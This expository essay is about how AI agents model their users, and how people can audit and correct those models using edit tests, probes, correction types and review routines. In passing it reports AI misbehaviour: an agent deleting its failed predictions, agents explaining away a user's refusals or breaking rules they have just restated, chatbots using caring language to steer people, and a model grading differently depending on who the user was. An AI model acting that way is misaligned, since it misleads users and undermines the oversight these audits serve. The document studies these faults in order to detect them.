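A single refusal would refute the claim but not the confidence score, since predictions at 0.55 should fail almost half the time. Only a run of dated entries with known outcomes can show whether the agent's predictions at 0.55 come true about 55% of the time, and an agent that deletes its failed predictions destroys that evidence.

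The permitted acts depend on the confidence in a way that arithmetic can make explicit. Gumbo, an assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on their user model, decides whether to show someone a suggestion by comparing the expected value of interrupting with that of keeping quiet. Let p be the probability that the person would value the suggestion, B the benefit if they do, C₁ the cost of bothering them for nothing and C₂ the cost of withholding something they'd have wanted. Interrupting is worth pB − (1 − p)C₁ and silence is worth −pC₂, so the assistant should speak up when

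p > C₁ / (B + C₁ + C₂).

Suppose that B is 5 and C₂ is 1 for Ana's cleaner. If an unwanted suggestion costs her 2, the agent may make the suggestion when its confidence is above 0.25. The same formula can cover booking a cleaner. An unwanted contract might cost her 18, which raises the threshold to 0.75. At a confidence of 0.55, the agent may therefore mention the cleaner but may not book one. In Gumbo, however, the language model also estimates the benefit and the costs from the same list of statements about the person. An agent with a mistaken view of Ana would therefore also misjudge how much a wrong booking would hurt her. If the entry lists the permitted acts, she can object to them before the agent does anything.

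The research systems contain some of these fields. Both the general user model and the Reflective Layer record evidence and confidence, and the decay score is a rough substitute for an expiry date. Neither records which acts an entry permits or what would refute it. Products offer less. According to Monteiro and colleagues, existing memory controls let people see, edit and delete entries or let them fade. They propose adding the evidence behind each inference, a chance to reject it before the assistant uses it, and separate approval for each recipient and purpose, which would supply part of the scope. They don't credit products with recording confidence, permitted acts or a condition for refutation. Without a condition for refutation, Ana's agent could go on explaining away her refusals.

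## Testing whether the agent acts on the model it shows

Suppose Ana deletes the entry "On reflection, Ana would rather pay for services that save her time" from her agent's memory page. If the agent bases its decisions on that page, it should now choose paid services less often. If it bases them on something else, it will keep choosing paid services as often as before, even though the entry is gone. The page will look the same in both cases, so Ana has to check the agent's choices to tell which has happened.

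### What the agent still has after the deletion

An agent can keep the conversation behind an entry after the entry is deleted. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* describes a page where users of Google's Gemini assistant can read and correct an overview of what it has learned about them. Removing a detail from the overview doesn't automatically delete the chat in which the user mentioned it, and switching off the memory feature doesn't erase the chat history. This doesn't prove that Gemini still uses the old chat. If Ana's agent works the same way, it still has her April message about her Saturdays.

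Linked accounts are another source. Gemini's memory draws on the user's other Google accounts and can take in details from rival chatbots. A budgeting agent would have at least a bank feed, which will keep receiving Ana's weeknight grocery payments no matter what she deletes.

A language model can also pick up a user's traits during a conversation. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared pairs of five-turn conversations on the same topics. One version contained cues that people associate with a race, gender or age group, such as a food, a hobby or a holiday, and the other had neutral wording. Neither named the group. Each conversation ended with the same request for five films. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations on all five models, while cues associated with White users changed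 them on none. These models had no stored profile that a user could have edited.

Even a user's email address can affect what an agent does. The coding tool Claude Code puts this address in the model's context. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities and set it tasks unrelated to the user, such as grading another assistant's reply. Claude's grades averaged 0.11 points out of 10 lower when the user was identified as a well-known AI researcher than when the user was identified as an ordinary American, and a few individual identities produced much larger shifts on some tasks. Ana isn't famous, and her address may change nothing, but anyone testing her agent should treat it as an input.

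A model may make assumptions about a person it knows nothing about. *DAIQ* (2025) tests whether models attribute a gender or race to the person asking a question that contains no demographic clue. Any such attribution has to come from training, and the paper reports evidence that it can shape later answers. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the internals of three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to work out the average user each one represented. All three defaulted to a male, European, middle-income user with good intentions and no strong politics, although only the good intentions came with high confidence. Holmov and colleagues think the ordinary chats they used probably shaped this default. If Ana's agent had a similar default, it would start with a guess about her income before seeing a bank statement.

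### The edit test

An edit test changes one entry and measures how far the agent's behaviour changes with it. For Ana, an auditor could run it like this:

1. Choose decisions that the entry should affect, and write down in advance in which direction. Here they are choices between paying for someone else's time and spending her own, such as hiring a window cleaner or buying a squeegee.
2. Turn them into tasks with two options each. Keep the prices and wording identical in every round, and put the paid service first in half of the tasks.
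3. Run the tasks on a copy of the agent that can't spend real money, with the entry in place.
4. Restore the copy to its starting state, delete the entry and run the same tasks again. Without the reset, the agent might learn from the first round.
5. Run the tasks a third time for a person with no history, as a baseline.

The order of the options can strongly affect an agent's choice. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had AI agents choose between two products on a shopping site. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to buy a product if it viewed that product first, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely. If the paid service always came first in Ana's tasks, an order bias could be mistaken for a belief about her.

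The options also need to be close enough for the entry to change the choice. The shopping agents tended to follow one dominant cue. Llama 4 Maverick was 30 percentage points more likely to choose the cheaper product when customer ratings differed, and 93 points more likely when they were equal. An auditor who offers Ana's agent an excellent cleaner and a broken mop will see the same choice with or without the entry, and might wrongly conclude that the entry has no effect.

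Step 5 could use more than one blank person. Zhong and colleagues compared each identity with 70 ordinary people and checked whether its shift was larger than the differences among those people. They also found that a model's reasoning was a poor guide to what had influenced it. A second model read the reasoning in 14,066 trials and found that only 118 explicitly mentioned who the user was. So an auditor should count the choices Ana's agent makes and treat its explanations as weak evidence.

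### Eighty, seventy-two and forty

Suppose the agent chose the paid service in 80 of 100 tasks with the entry in place and in 72 after the deletion. For a person with no history, it chose the paid service in 40. The agent's picture of Ana therefore accounts for 40 extra choices. Someone who had seen only the memory page would credit all 40 to the entry, because nothing else on the page is about paying to save time. The deletion removed

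(80 − 72) / (80 − 40) = 0.2,

or a fifth of the entry's apparent effect.

The other 32 choices depend on something that Ana's edit didn't affect. The auditor can look for it by removing other sources one at a time, such as the April message, the delivery payments or the link to her inbox. The reductions from each removal may not add up to 32 because sources can overlap. If the April message and the entry are each enough to make the agent favour paid services, deleting only one changes nothing, and the effect disappears only when both are deleted.

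For the same reason, a drop of 8 doesn't prove that the entry is weak. To measure the entry's effect on its own, the auditor would add it to the profile of the person with no history. If the count rose from 40 to 75, the entry would have a strong effect on its own, but in Ana's case it would mostly duplicate information the agent had from elsewhere.

The baseline of 40 isn't neutral either, because it includes the model's default assumptions about customers and would include any built-in preference for services that pay the vendor a commission. Such a preference could add the same amount to all three counts, in which case subtracting one count from another would cancel it out.

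The results show Ana that deleting the entry gave her little control over the agent's choices. This holds only for the kinds of decision in the test, and only if the agent behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. The results don't show whether the agent is right about her. Its inference from her payments may be correct, and it may have drawn that inference again in good faith after she deleted the entry.

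### Random variation between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can make different choices in the same task on two runs. If the 100 tasks in each round were independent, a gap of 8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 20. The deletion might have had no effect, or it might have removed half of the 40 extra choices. The gap between 72 and 40 would have an interval from about 19 to 45, so Ana can be confident that the agent still favours paid services on her behalf. She can be much less confident that her deletion had any effect.

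Running the same tasks in both rounds allows a sharper comparison, because the auditor can see which choices switched. If eight tasks switched away from the paid service and none switched towards it, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in a hundred tests. If twenty switched away and twelve switched towards it, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five. The net change is eight in both cases, so a test report that gives only the totals does not distinguish them.

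It also helps to delete an irrelevant entry, such as Ana's favourite colour, and count how many choices switch anyway. Yan and colleagues used a version of this control when they altered a model's internal state. They also tried a random change of the same size, which had almost no effect on how many race-associated films the model recommended.

An auditor who gets a borderline result needs more tasks. With two independent sets of tasks, an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 8 percentage points requires about 440 tasks in each set. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) reports a borderline effect of a profile edit with 40 films per genre, which vanished with about three times as many. New tasks are more useful than repeats of the same few, because ten runs of one window-cleaning task mostly give information about window cleaning. Cherep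 and colleagues used standard errors that allow for such similarity within groups of trials.

### One sentence that changes what an agent buys

In some systems, a written profile has a very large effect on what the agent chooses. Cherep and colleagues gave six of their models a short description of the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user highly values recommendations from experts." Each agent then looked at two product pages and put one product in the cart. When the description mentioned trust in experts, the agents almost always chose the product with an expert recommendation and largely ignored price and ratings. When it expressed distrust of experts, the recommendation lost nearly all its effect, while price and ratings still mattered. Cherep and colleagues compare these profiles to switches, because stating one preference largely suppressed the others.

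If Ana's agent worked this way, deleting the entry should have changed far more than eight choices. The small drop suggests either that the sentence on the page doesn't reach the agent when it decides, or that the agent gets the same information from her records. The shoppers' agents had only one or two statements about the user, and no records like hers.

The switch-like behaviour would be a problem for Ana even if her deletion worked perfectly. She wants to save, but she may also want her Saturdays free. An agent that treats "short of time" as a switch would give up her savings whenever the two conflict, and one that treats "wants to save" as a switch would never hire anyone. In the experiments, thirty people who chose between the same products responded much less strongly to price, ratings and persuasive messages than the agents did. An auditor can test for this fault by raising the cleaner's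 price in steps, from cheap to absurdly high, and checking whether the agent ever changes its choice.

### Recommenders with editable profiles

The evidence from recommender systems is more mixed. Most represent a person as a long list of numbers that nobody can read, but several research groups have replaced the list with a paragraph that the person can edit. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, built such a system for films, clothes and music. For films, one model describes each trailer, another condenses the descriptions of everything a person has watched into a profile, and the system uses that profile to rank the catalogue.

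They then ran an edit test on every genre. In one version, a language model rewrote the profile to remove all references to a genre the person liked, and in the other it inserted a single mention of a genre that was missing. The effect of an edit was

Δr = r(edited profile) − r(original profile),

where r is the share of the top recommendations that belong to the genre. Removing a genre lowered its share, and adding one raised it, though some genres moved much more than others. Drama was hard to shift in either direction because about half of the films in the catalogue carry that label. In the clothing data, two other language models checked the edits and judged that more than 98% had left the rest of the profile intact. An edit test needs this check, since a rewrite that also changes something else would get the credit for both changes.

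A person can also correct a profile by adding a denial, but the agent may not act on it. When Öncel and colleagues changed "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror", only a version of the system trained on profiles containing dislikes consistently recommended less horror. The standard version was trained only on positive statements. If Ana replaced her agent's entry with "Ana does not want to pay for cleaning", an agent with this weakness could respond mainly to the word "cleaning". An auditor should test both deleting an entry and adding a denial.

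Reading from the text also made the recommendations less accurate. On a standard measure of ranking quality, the film system scored 3% to 6% lower than the conventional recommenders it was built on, and the music system 9% to 32% lower. Öncel and colleagues regard this as competitive, which seems generous for a loss of nearly a third. Their system can also use a numerical summary of a person's past choices when it has one. This is more accurate, but editing the text does not change that summary. A vendor that wanted better recommendations would have a reason to use the summary, so the auditor has to test the version customers get.

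Mamie and van den Bergh found a case where editing a profile failed to shift predicted ratings toward the new genre. They reproduced a 2024 system by Ramos and colleagues that writes a profile from a person's reviews and uses it to predict the person's film ratings. Ramos and colleagues had presented the profile as something users could correct. Mamie and van den Bergh changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime thrillers and had the system score 330 films. Predicted ratings rose by 0.07 on a five-point scale, but by nearly the same amount for romance, action and crime. The share of crime films in the top 50 went from 28% to 30%, and the differences between genres were not statistically significant.

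They traced the failure to training. The system had learned to predict ratings only for films that people had chosen to watch and review, so it had no examples of a film that didn't suit somebody. It could do well by learning that some people rate generously and some films get high ratings, without matching a person's tastes to a film. In a separate test, the system had to pick out a film each person had liked from among 99 they hadn't interacted with. It did barely better than chance and worse than ranking the films by popularity. Editing the profile therefore changed how generously the system predicted the person would rate films, but had almost no effect on what it recommended.

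This failure is easy to miss because the profile did affect the output, explaining nearly half of the variation in predicted ratings. An auditor who asked Ana's agent to score cleaning services before and after her edit might see every score fall and conclude that the edit had worked, while the agent went on booking the same service. The test has to measure which option the agent chooses.

### Reading the model's picture from inside

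A behavioural test can show that the agent draws on another source without showing what that source contains. When the source is the network itself, researchers can look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label, such as "older adult", from those numbers. In 2024, researchers built a prototype dashboard for the open-weight chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B. It used probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let people see and change the model's internal picture of them. In a later study, *What Kind of User Are You?*, the same group (Chen, Wu and colleagues) found similar internal user models in several other open-weight chatbots.

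Probes of this kind can fail on ordinary conversation. Holmov and colleagues used a 2025 method to train probes on prompts that stated or strongly hinted at the user's traits. The probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural chats, where the model had to infer the traits. For those chats, they scored the probes against the model's own answers to questions about the user, because a probe should reveal what the model has concluded, whether or not it is true.

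Their alternative, Belief Self-Distillation, learns from natural chats. The researchers give a model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes that include gender, income and intent. They then take the model's activations, h, at the end of the conversation and compress them into a list of 128 numbers:

v = A·h.

A second copy of the model gets the same questions without the conversation. The researchers add the compressed list to this copy's own activations, h′:

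h′ + B·v.

They adjust A and B until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. The second copy never saw the conversation, so everything it appears to know about this user must have come through v. Probes that read v scored 0.67 on the natural chats.

The researchers can also edit v, which amounts to an edit test inside the network. When they tried to change the user's gender, income or another attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's answers about that attribute changed 78% of the time. Editing the uncompressed activations changed them 21% of the time, and a random change of the same size did so 13% of the time. Answers about the other 12 attributes also changed 37% of the time on average, so correcting the model's view of Ana's income might alter its view of her education too.

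A system's internal model of its user may have no effect on what the system does, even if a probe can read it. Mamie and van den Bergh changed their recommender's activations until a probe's estimated probability that the user preferred crime films rose from 6% to 100%, yet the average rank of crime films moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330. Yan and colleagues therefore looked for internal signals that correlated with behaviour. In their film experiments, larger differences between a model's activations for the cued and neutral conversations predicted larger shifts in its recommendations. The correlation reached 0.87 in the strongest case and was weak where the cues had little effect on the recommendations.

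They then removed the part of the activations associated with one type of cue. On Qwen3-8B, this changed the recommendations by up to nine times as much as a written instruction to ignore demographics did. On Mistral-7B, the written instruction sometimes pushed the recommendations further towards the stereotype. So Ana can't assume that telling her agent to disregard its view of her will make it do so. But the removal was often imprecise. Content associated with the targeted cue fell significantly in seven of 18 settings, and content associated with the conversation's other cue stayed the same in only three of those seven.

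Yan and colleagues also point out that a cue introduces a topic as well as hinting at who the user is. If a user mentions a holiday, a model may recommend films about that holiday without having concluded anything about the user's race. Similarly, when Ana complains about housework, her agent might suggest cleaners just because she raised the subject. An internal signal that tracks those suggestions would not show that the agent had formed a view about what she would want on reflection.

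The list of 13 attributes is another limit, because auditors can only probe for conclusions they have thought of. Ana's auditor would need a probe for "would rather pay than lose time", and the model's answer could depend on how the question was worded. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) takes a more flexible approach, training a second model to answer questions about the first from its activations. It reports that the decoder accurately recovers user attributes and can reveal a model's use of hints that the model itself didn't report. All these methods need access to the network's internals. Yan and colleagues, like Holmov and colleagues, worked with open-weight models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. If Ana's vendor licenses a closed model from another company, the vendor may not be able to run a probe either.

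## How principals correct the model, and which errors they miss

Ana can use an edit test to find out whether changing an entry changes what her agent does. But first she has to notice that something is wrong and decide how to correct it. Software can help a good deal with choosing a correction and making it last. Noticing the error is harder, because people readily accept false statements about themselves and may even justify them.

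### Matching the correction to the fault

Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (May 2026) describes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah who told his chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a holiday plan. The chatbot then brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule, and again when he complained about a frustrating day at work. The information was correct, so rewording the entry would not have helped him, and he needed a limit on where the chatbot could use it.

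The same article describes other faults. Someone tells a chatbot about training for a marathon, tears a knee ligament and never mentions the injury, so the meal plans still suit a runner. A parent asks about a child's ADHD symptoms, and weeks later the chatbot tailors productivity advice to attention problems it wrongly attributes to the parent. Google gave its own hypothetical case, in which a man's many golf-course photos lead its system to conclude that he is a keen golfer, when he only goes there for his son. Shared accounts cause similar mix-ups. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants shared an account and found the tool drawing inferences from the other person's chats.

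These faults call for different corrections, and Ana's agent could offer six.

| Correction | When it fits | Example from Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the entry | It describes somebody else, or came from a task that says nothing about her | "Ana is looking for a care home", after she compared prices for a neighbour |
| Amend it | It is partly right | "Has groceries delivered for convenience" becomes "has groceries delivered because the bus ride is long" |
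| Limit it to one context | It is true but irrelevant elsewhere | "Buys the cheapest option" covers the weekly shop but not presents |
| Give it an expiry date | It is true for now | "Short of time" lapses when her evening course ends |
| Forbid its use by others | She accepts it but doesn't want it passed on | "Pays to avoid housework" stays out of reach of cleaning companies |
| Keep it, but withdraw permission to act | She is unsure about it, or wants advice without purchases | The agent may mention a cleaner but may not book one |

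Deletion is the most familiar of these, but it works poorly for a predicted wish because it leaves no record that Ana objected. If the entry stays, marked "rejected by Ana on 6 May, because she would rather finish her deposit", the agent has her objection and her reason. Deletion suits private information better, because a person who wants an illness forgotten doesn't want a permanent note that she rejected an entry about it. She probably wants the source message deleted too.

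Monteiro and colleagues similarly suggest correction or retraction for inferences that misrepresent someone, restriction for accurate ones that the person wants kept private, and decay for those tied to a passing moment. One participant, whose single request the tool had presented as a lasting trait, wanted simply to reply, "chat, you're wrong." Another wanted information useful within one task to disappear when the task ended.

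Participants wanted to approve each action taken by tools that act on someone's behalf. Monteiro and colleagues warn that constant requests for permission could become a burden. Ana could reduce that burden by letting the agent make any purchase she can cancel for free and requiring her approval for the rest.

The article lists cruder controls. Besides editing and deleting entries, people can turn memory off, and Google lets them block a particular fact from resurfacing while keeping personalisation on. Many people don't know about these settings or never check them. Del Rosario ended up using separate chatbots for separate parts of his life, a makeshift way of limiting entries to one context.

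### Asking first and listening afterwards

Once Ana has made a correction, her agent has to store it, find it when it becomes relevant and follow it. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built a system for this called PAHF. Before acting, the agent searches its notes about the person. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks a question and stores the answer. If the person objects to the result, a language model decides whether the objection contains a lasting preference and, if so, writes it into the notes.

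In the paper's illustration, Kate asks a household robot for her favourite drink. The robot has no notes, so it asks, learns that she likes Coke and brings one. The next day she says she is sleepy and wants a drink. It brings Coke again, and she explains that she prefers tea when she's sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but her taste has changed and she now wants coffee. Asking in advance could prevent a mistake on the first day, but on the other two days the robot already had a relevant note, so it didn't ask.

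Liang and colleagues turn this into a mathematical result. Suppose an agent carries out T tasks for someone whose preferences change K times, and a share γ of the tasks is ambiguous. On each ambiguous task, the agent asks k questions with m equally informative answers. After the first mistake that follows each change, it learns the right answer. Then its expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to

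K + γ·T·m^(−k).

Asking in advance shrinks the second term quickly. With two questions and three possible answers to each, m^(−k) is one ninth. But questions about ambiguous requests don't reduce the first term. An agent that never learns from its mistakes can keep applying an outdated preference, so its errors grow in proportion to T.

The researchers tested this with simulated people, played by language models or fixed rules, in household tasks and online shopping. Each agent learned a person's preferences and took a test without further feedback. Then they changed the preferences, let the agent learn again and gave it a second test. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each agent got right.

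| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Learns from objections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions beforehand did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Its notes were out of date but looked conclusive, so it stopped asking. In shopping, it improved but still trailed the agents that learned from objections. Most of the gain came from objections, while questions mainly prevented mistakes early on, when the agent knew little.

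An agent that learns from objections can do harm before it is corrected, and the scores don't measure that harm. A wrong drink does little harm, but Ana's agent might have to sign a cleaning contract to learn that she didn't want one. PAHF also makes auditing harder, because when a new note resembles an old one, a language model merges the two and replaces the old text. An auditor would want the old note kept, along with any objection that the model classified as unimportant and never stored.

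### From a note to a rule the software can check

An agent may not follow a correction even when the correction is in its prompt. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections that one person had given to coding agents over about two months, such as instructions to clean up temporary files. They then gave six models 19 new tasks with 29 points at which one of the person's preferences applied. With no information about the preferences, the models satisfied 31.6% of them. With Mem0, a system that stores past interactions and retrieves relevant ones, they satisfied 42.5%. With all the rules in the prompt, they satisfied 55.0%. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it.

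The best result, 70.1%, came from attaching to each rule a statement of when it applies and how to check it, then checking the agent's work. Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce on this idea. The software turns conversational corrections into such rules, first determining whether a correction should last and which projects, conditions and exceptions it covers. If a rule's meaning remains unclear, it stays inactive. Otherwise, the software tries to write a check for it. A separate call to a language model labels test examples without seeing the intended answers, and the check is activated only if the labels match those answers and the check gives the expected results. During later tasks, TellOnce can block an action or send work back for revision. The current instruction takes precedence over a stored rule.

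Zhou and colleagues compared TellOnce with several memory systems on new tasks after learning had stopped, measuring the share of rounds or questions in which the agent's output violated at least one preference. On ClawArena, where the information available to the agent keeps changing, GPT-5.6 Sol violated a preference in 81.5% of rounds with the best competing system and 39.2% with TellOnce. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 88.1% and 68.8%. On travel planning, the three models tested had rates between 12.6% and 14.5% with TellOnce. Task scores stayed broadly the same. The improvement is large, but an agent with a 39.2% violation rate still needs monitoring.

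Judging by the checking step, software could enforce some of Ana's corrections but not others. It can easily check "Don't sign any contract longer than a month without asking me" before a payment goes out. "I care more about my savings than my Saturdays" requires a judgement about each purchase. If the software can't validate a check for a statement, it keeps the statement only as guidance. So Ana will often get firmer control by withdrawing a permission than by correcting the agent's description of her. Withdrawing a permission is useful even if she can't say what she would want on reflection, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should always obey her.

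Both research groups relied mainly on simulated users. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the simulated user corrected the agent when it got something wrong during training. Zhou and colleagues' simulated user could make at most one correction per question, but it checked the agent's work against a written list of the user's preferences. Ana has no such list, and she may never find out that a cheaper cleaner existed.

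### What makes people uncomfortable

Monteiro and colleagues' study of 18 ChatGPT users offers some evidence about which inferences people react to. The average comfort rating across the 215 inferences was 4.0 out of 5, and participants reported more interest than distress. Still, 14 of the 18 rated at least one inference 2 or lower.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when the inferences also surprised them. The average comfort rating was 1.74 for the 23 inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected, and 4.82 for the 82 that were neither. When one woman saw an inference that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected the system to infer it from her chats.

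Participants rated 22 inferences as inaccurate and uncomfortable, but they were also uncomfortable with 15 that they rated accurate. They found 23 of the 166 accurate inferences of little use. One participant who used ChatGPT for work, for example, didn't see why it should remember anything about family.

Discomfort is therefore a poor guide to error. Ana is unlikely to find the statement "Ana would rather pay for services that save her time" intrusive or surprising, and it sounds useful, which was also associated with greater comfort in the study. She could overlook that statement even if it were wrong, while objecting to an accurate note about a medical bill.

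Comfort also depended on who would use an inference. It averaged 3.75 when ChatGPT's provider would use it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it to target adverts, and 2.34 when outside tools would use it to act for the person. One participant explained that he had accepted some loss of privacy in return for help with emails, but that this did not extend to advertisers.

Monteiro and colleagues point out that their questions paired each recipient with one use, so the effects of the two can't be separated. About half of the participants didn't distinguish between advertisers and outside tools. The sample was also small, fairly young and familiar with AI. Even so, the ratings raise a concern for Ana, because her agent's vendor has all three roles. It talks to her, acts for her and earns money when she buys a certain service. If she judges the agent by how comfortable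 she feels with a familiar assistant, she may give it access she would refuse an advertiser.

### A convincing account of yourself

After 20 people had chatted with Day for a month, Yun and colleagues showed each of them what a model had concluded about their values and why. Thirteen then agreed that AI can understand human values, and seven agreed that AI can have them. Some of the 13 may already have thought AI could understand human values. Their agreement is also weak evidence that the model was accurate, since its answers to the values questionnaire often differed from the participants' own.

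One participant's reaction shows how an explanation can change someone's answer. The model had underrated his concern for his country's security because he never mentioned it, but when he read its reasoning, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues interpret this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. He also thought, perhaps rightly, that the model had picked up a wish to be rich that he had tried to talk himself out of. His agreement can't settle either case, because a merely fluent explanation can persuade someone as well as a good one can.

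Yun and colleagues warn of what they call weaponized empathy, in which a chatbot sounds caring and understanding but is designed to steer people or extract information from them. They stress that a system can reflect someone's values perfectly while acting against their interests. Their study had no hidden purpose, but participants who read the model's reasoning still had no way to tell whose interests it served. To reduce the risk, Yun and colleagues suggest separating supportive messages from suggestions. For example, if Ana's agent tells her that she sounds worn out and deserves her Saturdays back, it shouldn't put a booking button under that sentence. They also want explanations to include the chat excerpts behind a conclusion, the case against it and the system's uncertainty.

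### Defending a choice you didn't make

Experiments on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another, suggest that Ana might not notice if the agent recorded the opposite of what she had told it. In the first one, which Johansson and colleagues published in 2005, people chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in 3 of the 15 rounds used a card trick to give them the one they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and that 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

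The effect extends beyond faces. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. *Magic on the Menu* describes a version close to household shopping. Supermarket customers tasted two jams or teas and picked one, then researchers turned over a double-ended jar so that the customers tasted the other product while explaining their preference.

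Wu (2026) tried the experiment with AI-written text in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI responses, chose the better one and explained why on the next page. For four of each person's choices, that page showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants detected 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of them detected none. One participant chose an explanation of how Lucifer came to share a name with the planet Venus, was then shown a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

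An entry on a memory page is much like that second page, because it presents a preference as Ana's own without the alternative or her original words. The comparison is limited, though, because Wu's participants were judging unfamiliar texts that didn't affect them. Their choices matched the labels already attached to those texts only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many preferences were weak. In earlier work on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Ana is probably surer about whether she wants to save for a deposit than about which chatbot answer she likes.

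Some participants may also notice a swap without saying so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence of this covert detection from behaviour and pupil measurements. In Wu's study, nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Covert detection matters for theories of self-knowledge, but an agent that learns from objections can't learn from errors that people notice and don't mention.

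Missing a swap can have lasting effects. Wu cites experiments in which swapping the faces people had chosen influenced their later choices, and others in which reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. If Ana approves a false entry, her next purchases may shift towards it, and the agent could then count them as confirmation that the entry is correct.

Ana can't depend on the agent's account of her earlier answer either. Wu also asked 15 language models to choose between texts, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always caught the error when their choice and reasoning were still in the conversation. When only the choice remained, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, although six models stayed reliable. If Ana and her agent disagree about what she said in April, they need a dated record of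 her words.

### Believing a false prediction

Choice blindness concerns preferences people have already expressed. Ana's agent makes claims about what she would want, and people may have even less to check those against. People often rate a description more favourably when they believe it is personal, even if everyone gets the same text. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) traces this Barnum effect, which Fell suspected in his own study, back to 1949.

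In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people complete assessments and play a simulated investment game. They then showed each person invented predictions about their future investing, attributed separately to AI, astrology and personality psychology. In the statistical analysis, the baseline validity rating, for a positive prediction attributed to AI, was 5.10 out of 7. Predictions attributed to astrology were rated 0.66 points lower, and those attributed to personality psychology were rated about the same as those attributed to AI.

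Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones. When reviewing her profile, Ana might therefore accept "values her free time" and reject "overspends when tired" even if the second were better supported. People who were more interested in investing found the predictions more believable, and Lee and colleagues found no clear evidence that a more analytical style of thinking protected people. Because participants received no accurate predictions, the experiment shows that people can find false predictions convincing but doesn't measure how well they tell them from true ones.

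### A review routine for Ana

Ana could use these findings to check her agent's profile of her. The experiments support parts of the following routine but don't test it as a whole.

Ana's profile may hold far more entries than she can read with care, so she begins with those that could cost her most. She picks five recurring or non-refundable payments from her bank statement and asks the agent which entry it relied on for each. Starting from the bank statement prevents the agent from deciding what she sees. She also draws five entries at random from the rest, since a harmless-looking entry may matter later. If 10% of those entries are wrong and she recognises 60% of the errors she reads, she will find at least one error among the five random entries in about 27% of reviews. Over four reviews with new entries each time, her chance of finding at least one rises to 71%.

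Before she sees an entry, she answers the question behind it in writing. Yun and colleagues suggest prompts such as "tell me what you think first", which make people form a view before they see the system's. For the entry about the cleaner, she is given the price, the hours she spends on cleaning and the commission, and asked whether she would take a one-month trial. She writes "No, I'd rather finish the deposit by December" and dates her answer. She then sees the agent's prediction next to her own answer, with the source messages first and the explanation last.

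The principal's first answer can be mistaken, and she may change her mind after seeing the evidence. If she does, she keeps both answers and notes what changed her mind. Learning that something takes four hours a week is a better reason to revise a savings plan than being impressed by how well the agent put its case.

The third step is to mix in some plausible false entries to measure how many errors Ana misses. When Yun and colleagues showed people unlabelled answers written in their name, an answer meant to express the opposite of their views averaged 2.27 out of 6 on personal questions, against 4.83 for one based on their chats. Answers based on random values averaged 3.70, partly because some were vague and pleasant enough to suit anybody. Two participants gave high ratings to both an answer and its supposed opposite, because each expressed something they believed. "Ana hates saving"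 would therefore be too easy to catch. Her sister could instead change the reason in a true entry, or reverse one of Ana's written answers from a previous review.

Suppose Ana catches c of s planted errors and finds f real ones. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, an estimate of the number of real errors in the batch is

f × s / c.

If a principal catches three of five planted errors and finds two real ones, the estimated number of real errors is 2 × 5 / 3, or about 3.3, so she has probably missed one. Five planted errors give only a rough estimate, because her true catch rate could be from about 23% to 88%. If she catches 12 of 20 over four reviews, the range narrows to 39% to 78%. She probably catches a smaller share of errors in everyday use, because during a review she knows that some entries are false.

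The planted entries must stay out of the agent's working memory, and someone should tell Ana which ones they were as soon as she finishes. The swapped-choice experiments suggest that a false preference she has just endorsed could otherwise influence her real ones.

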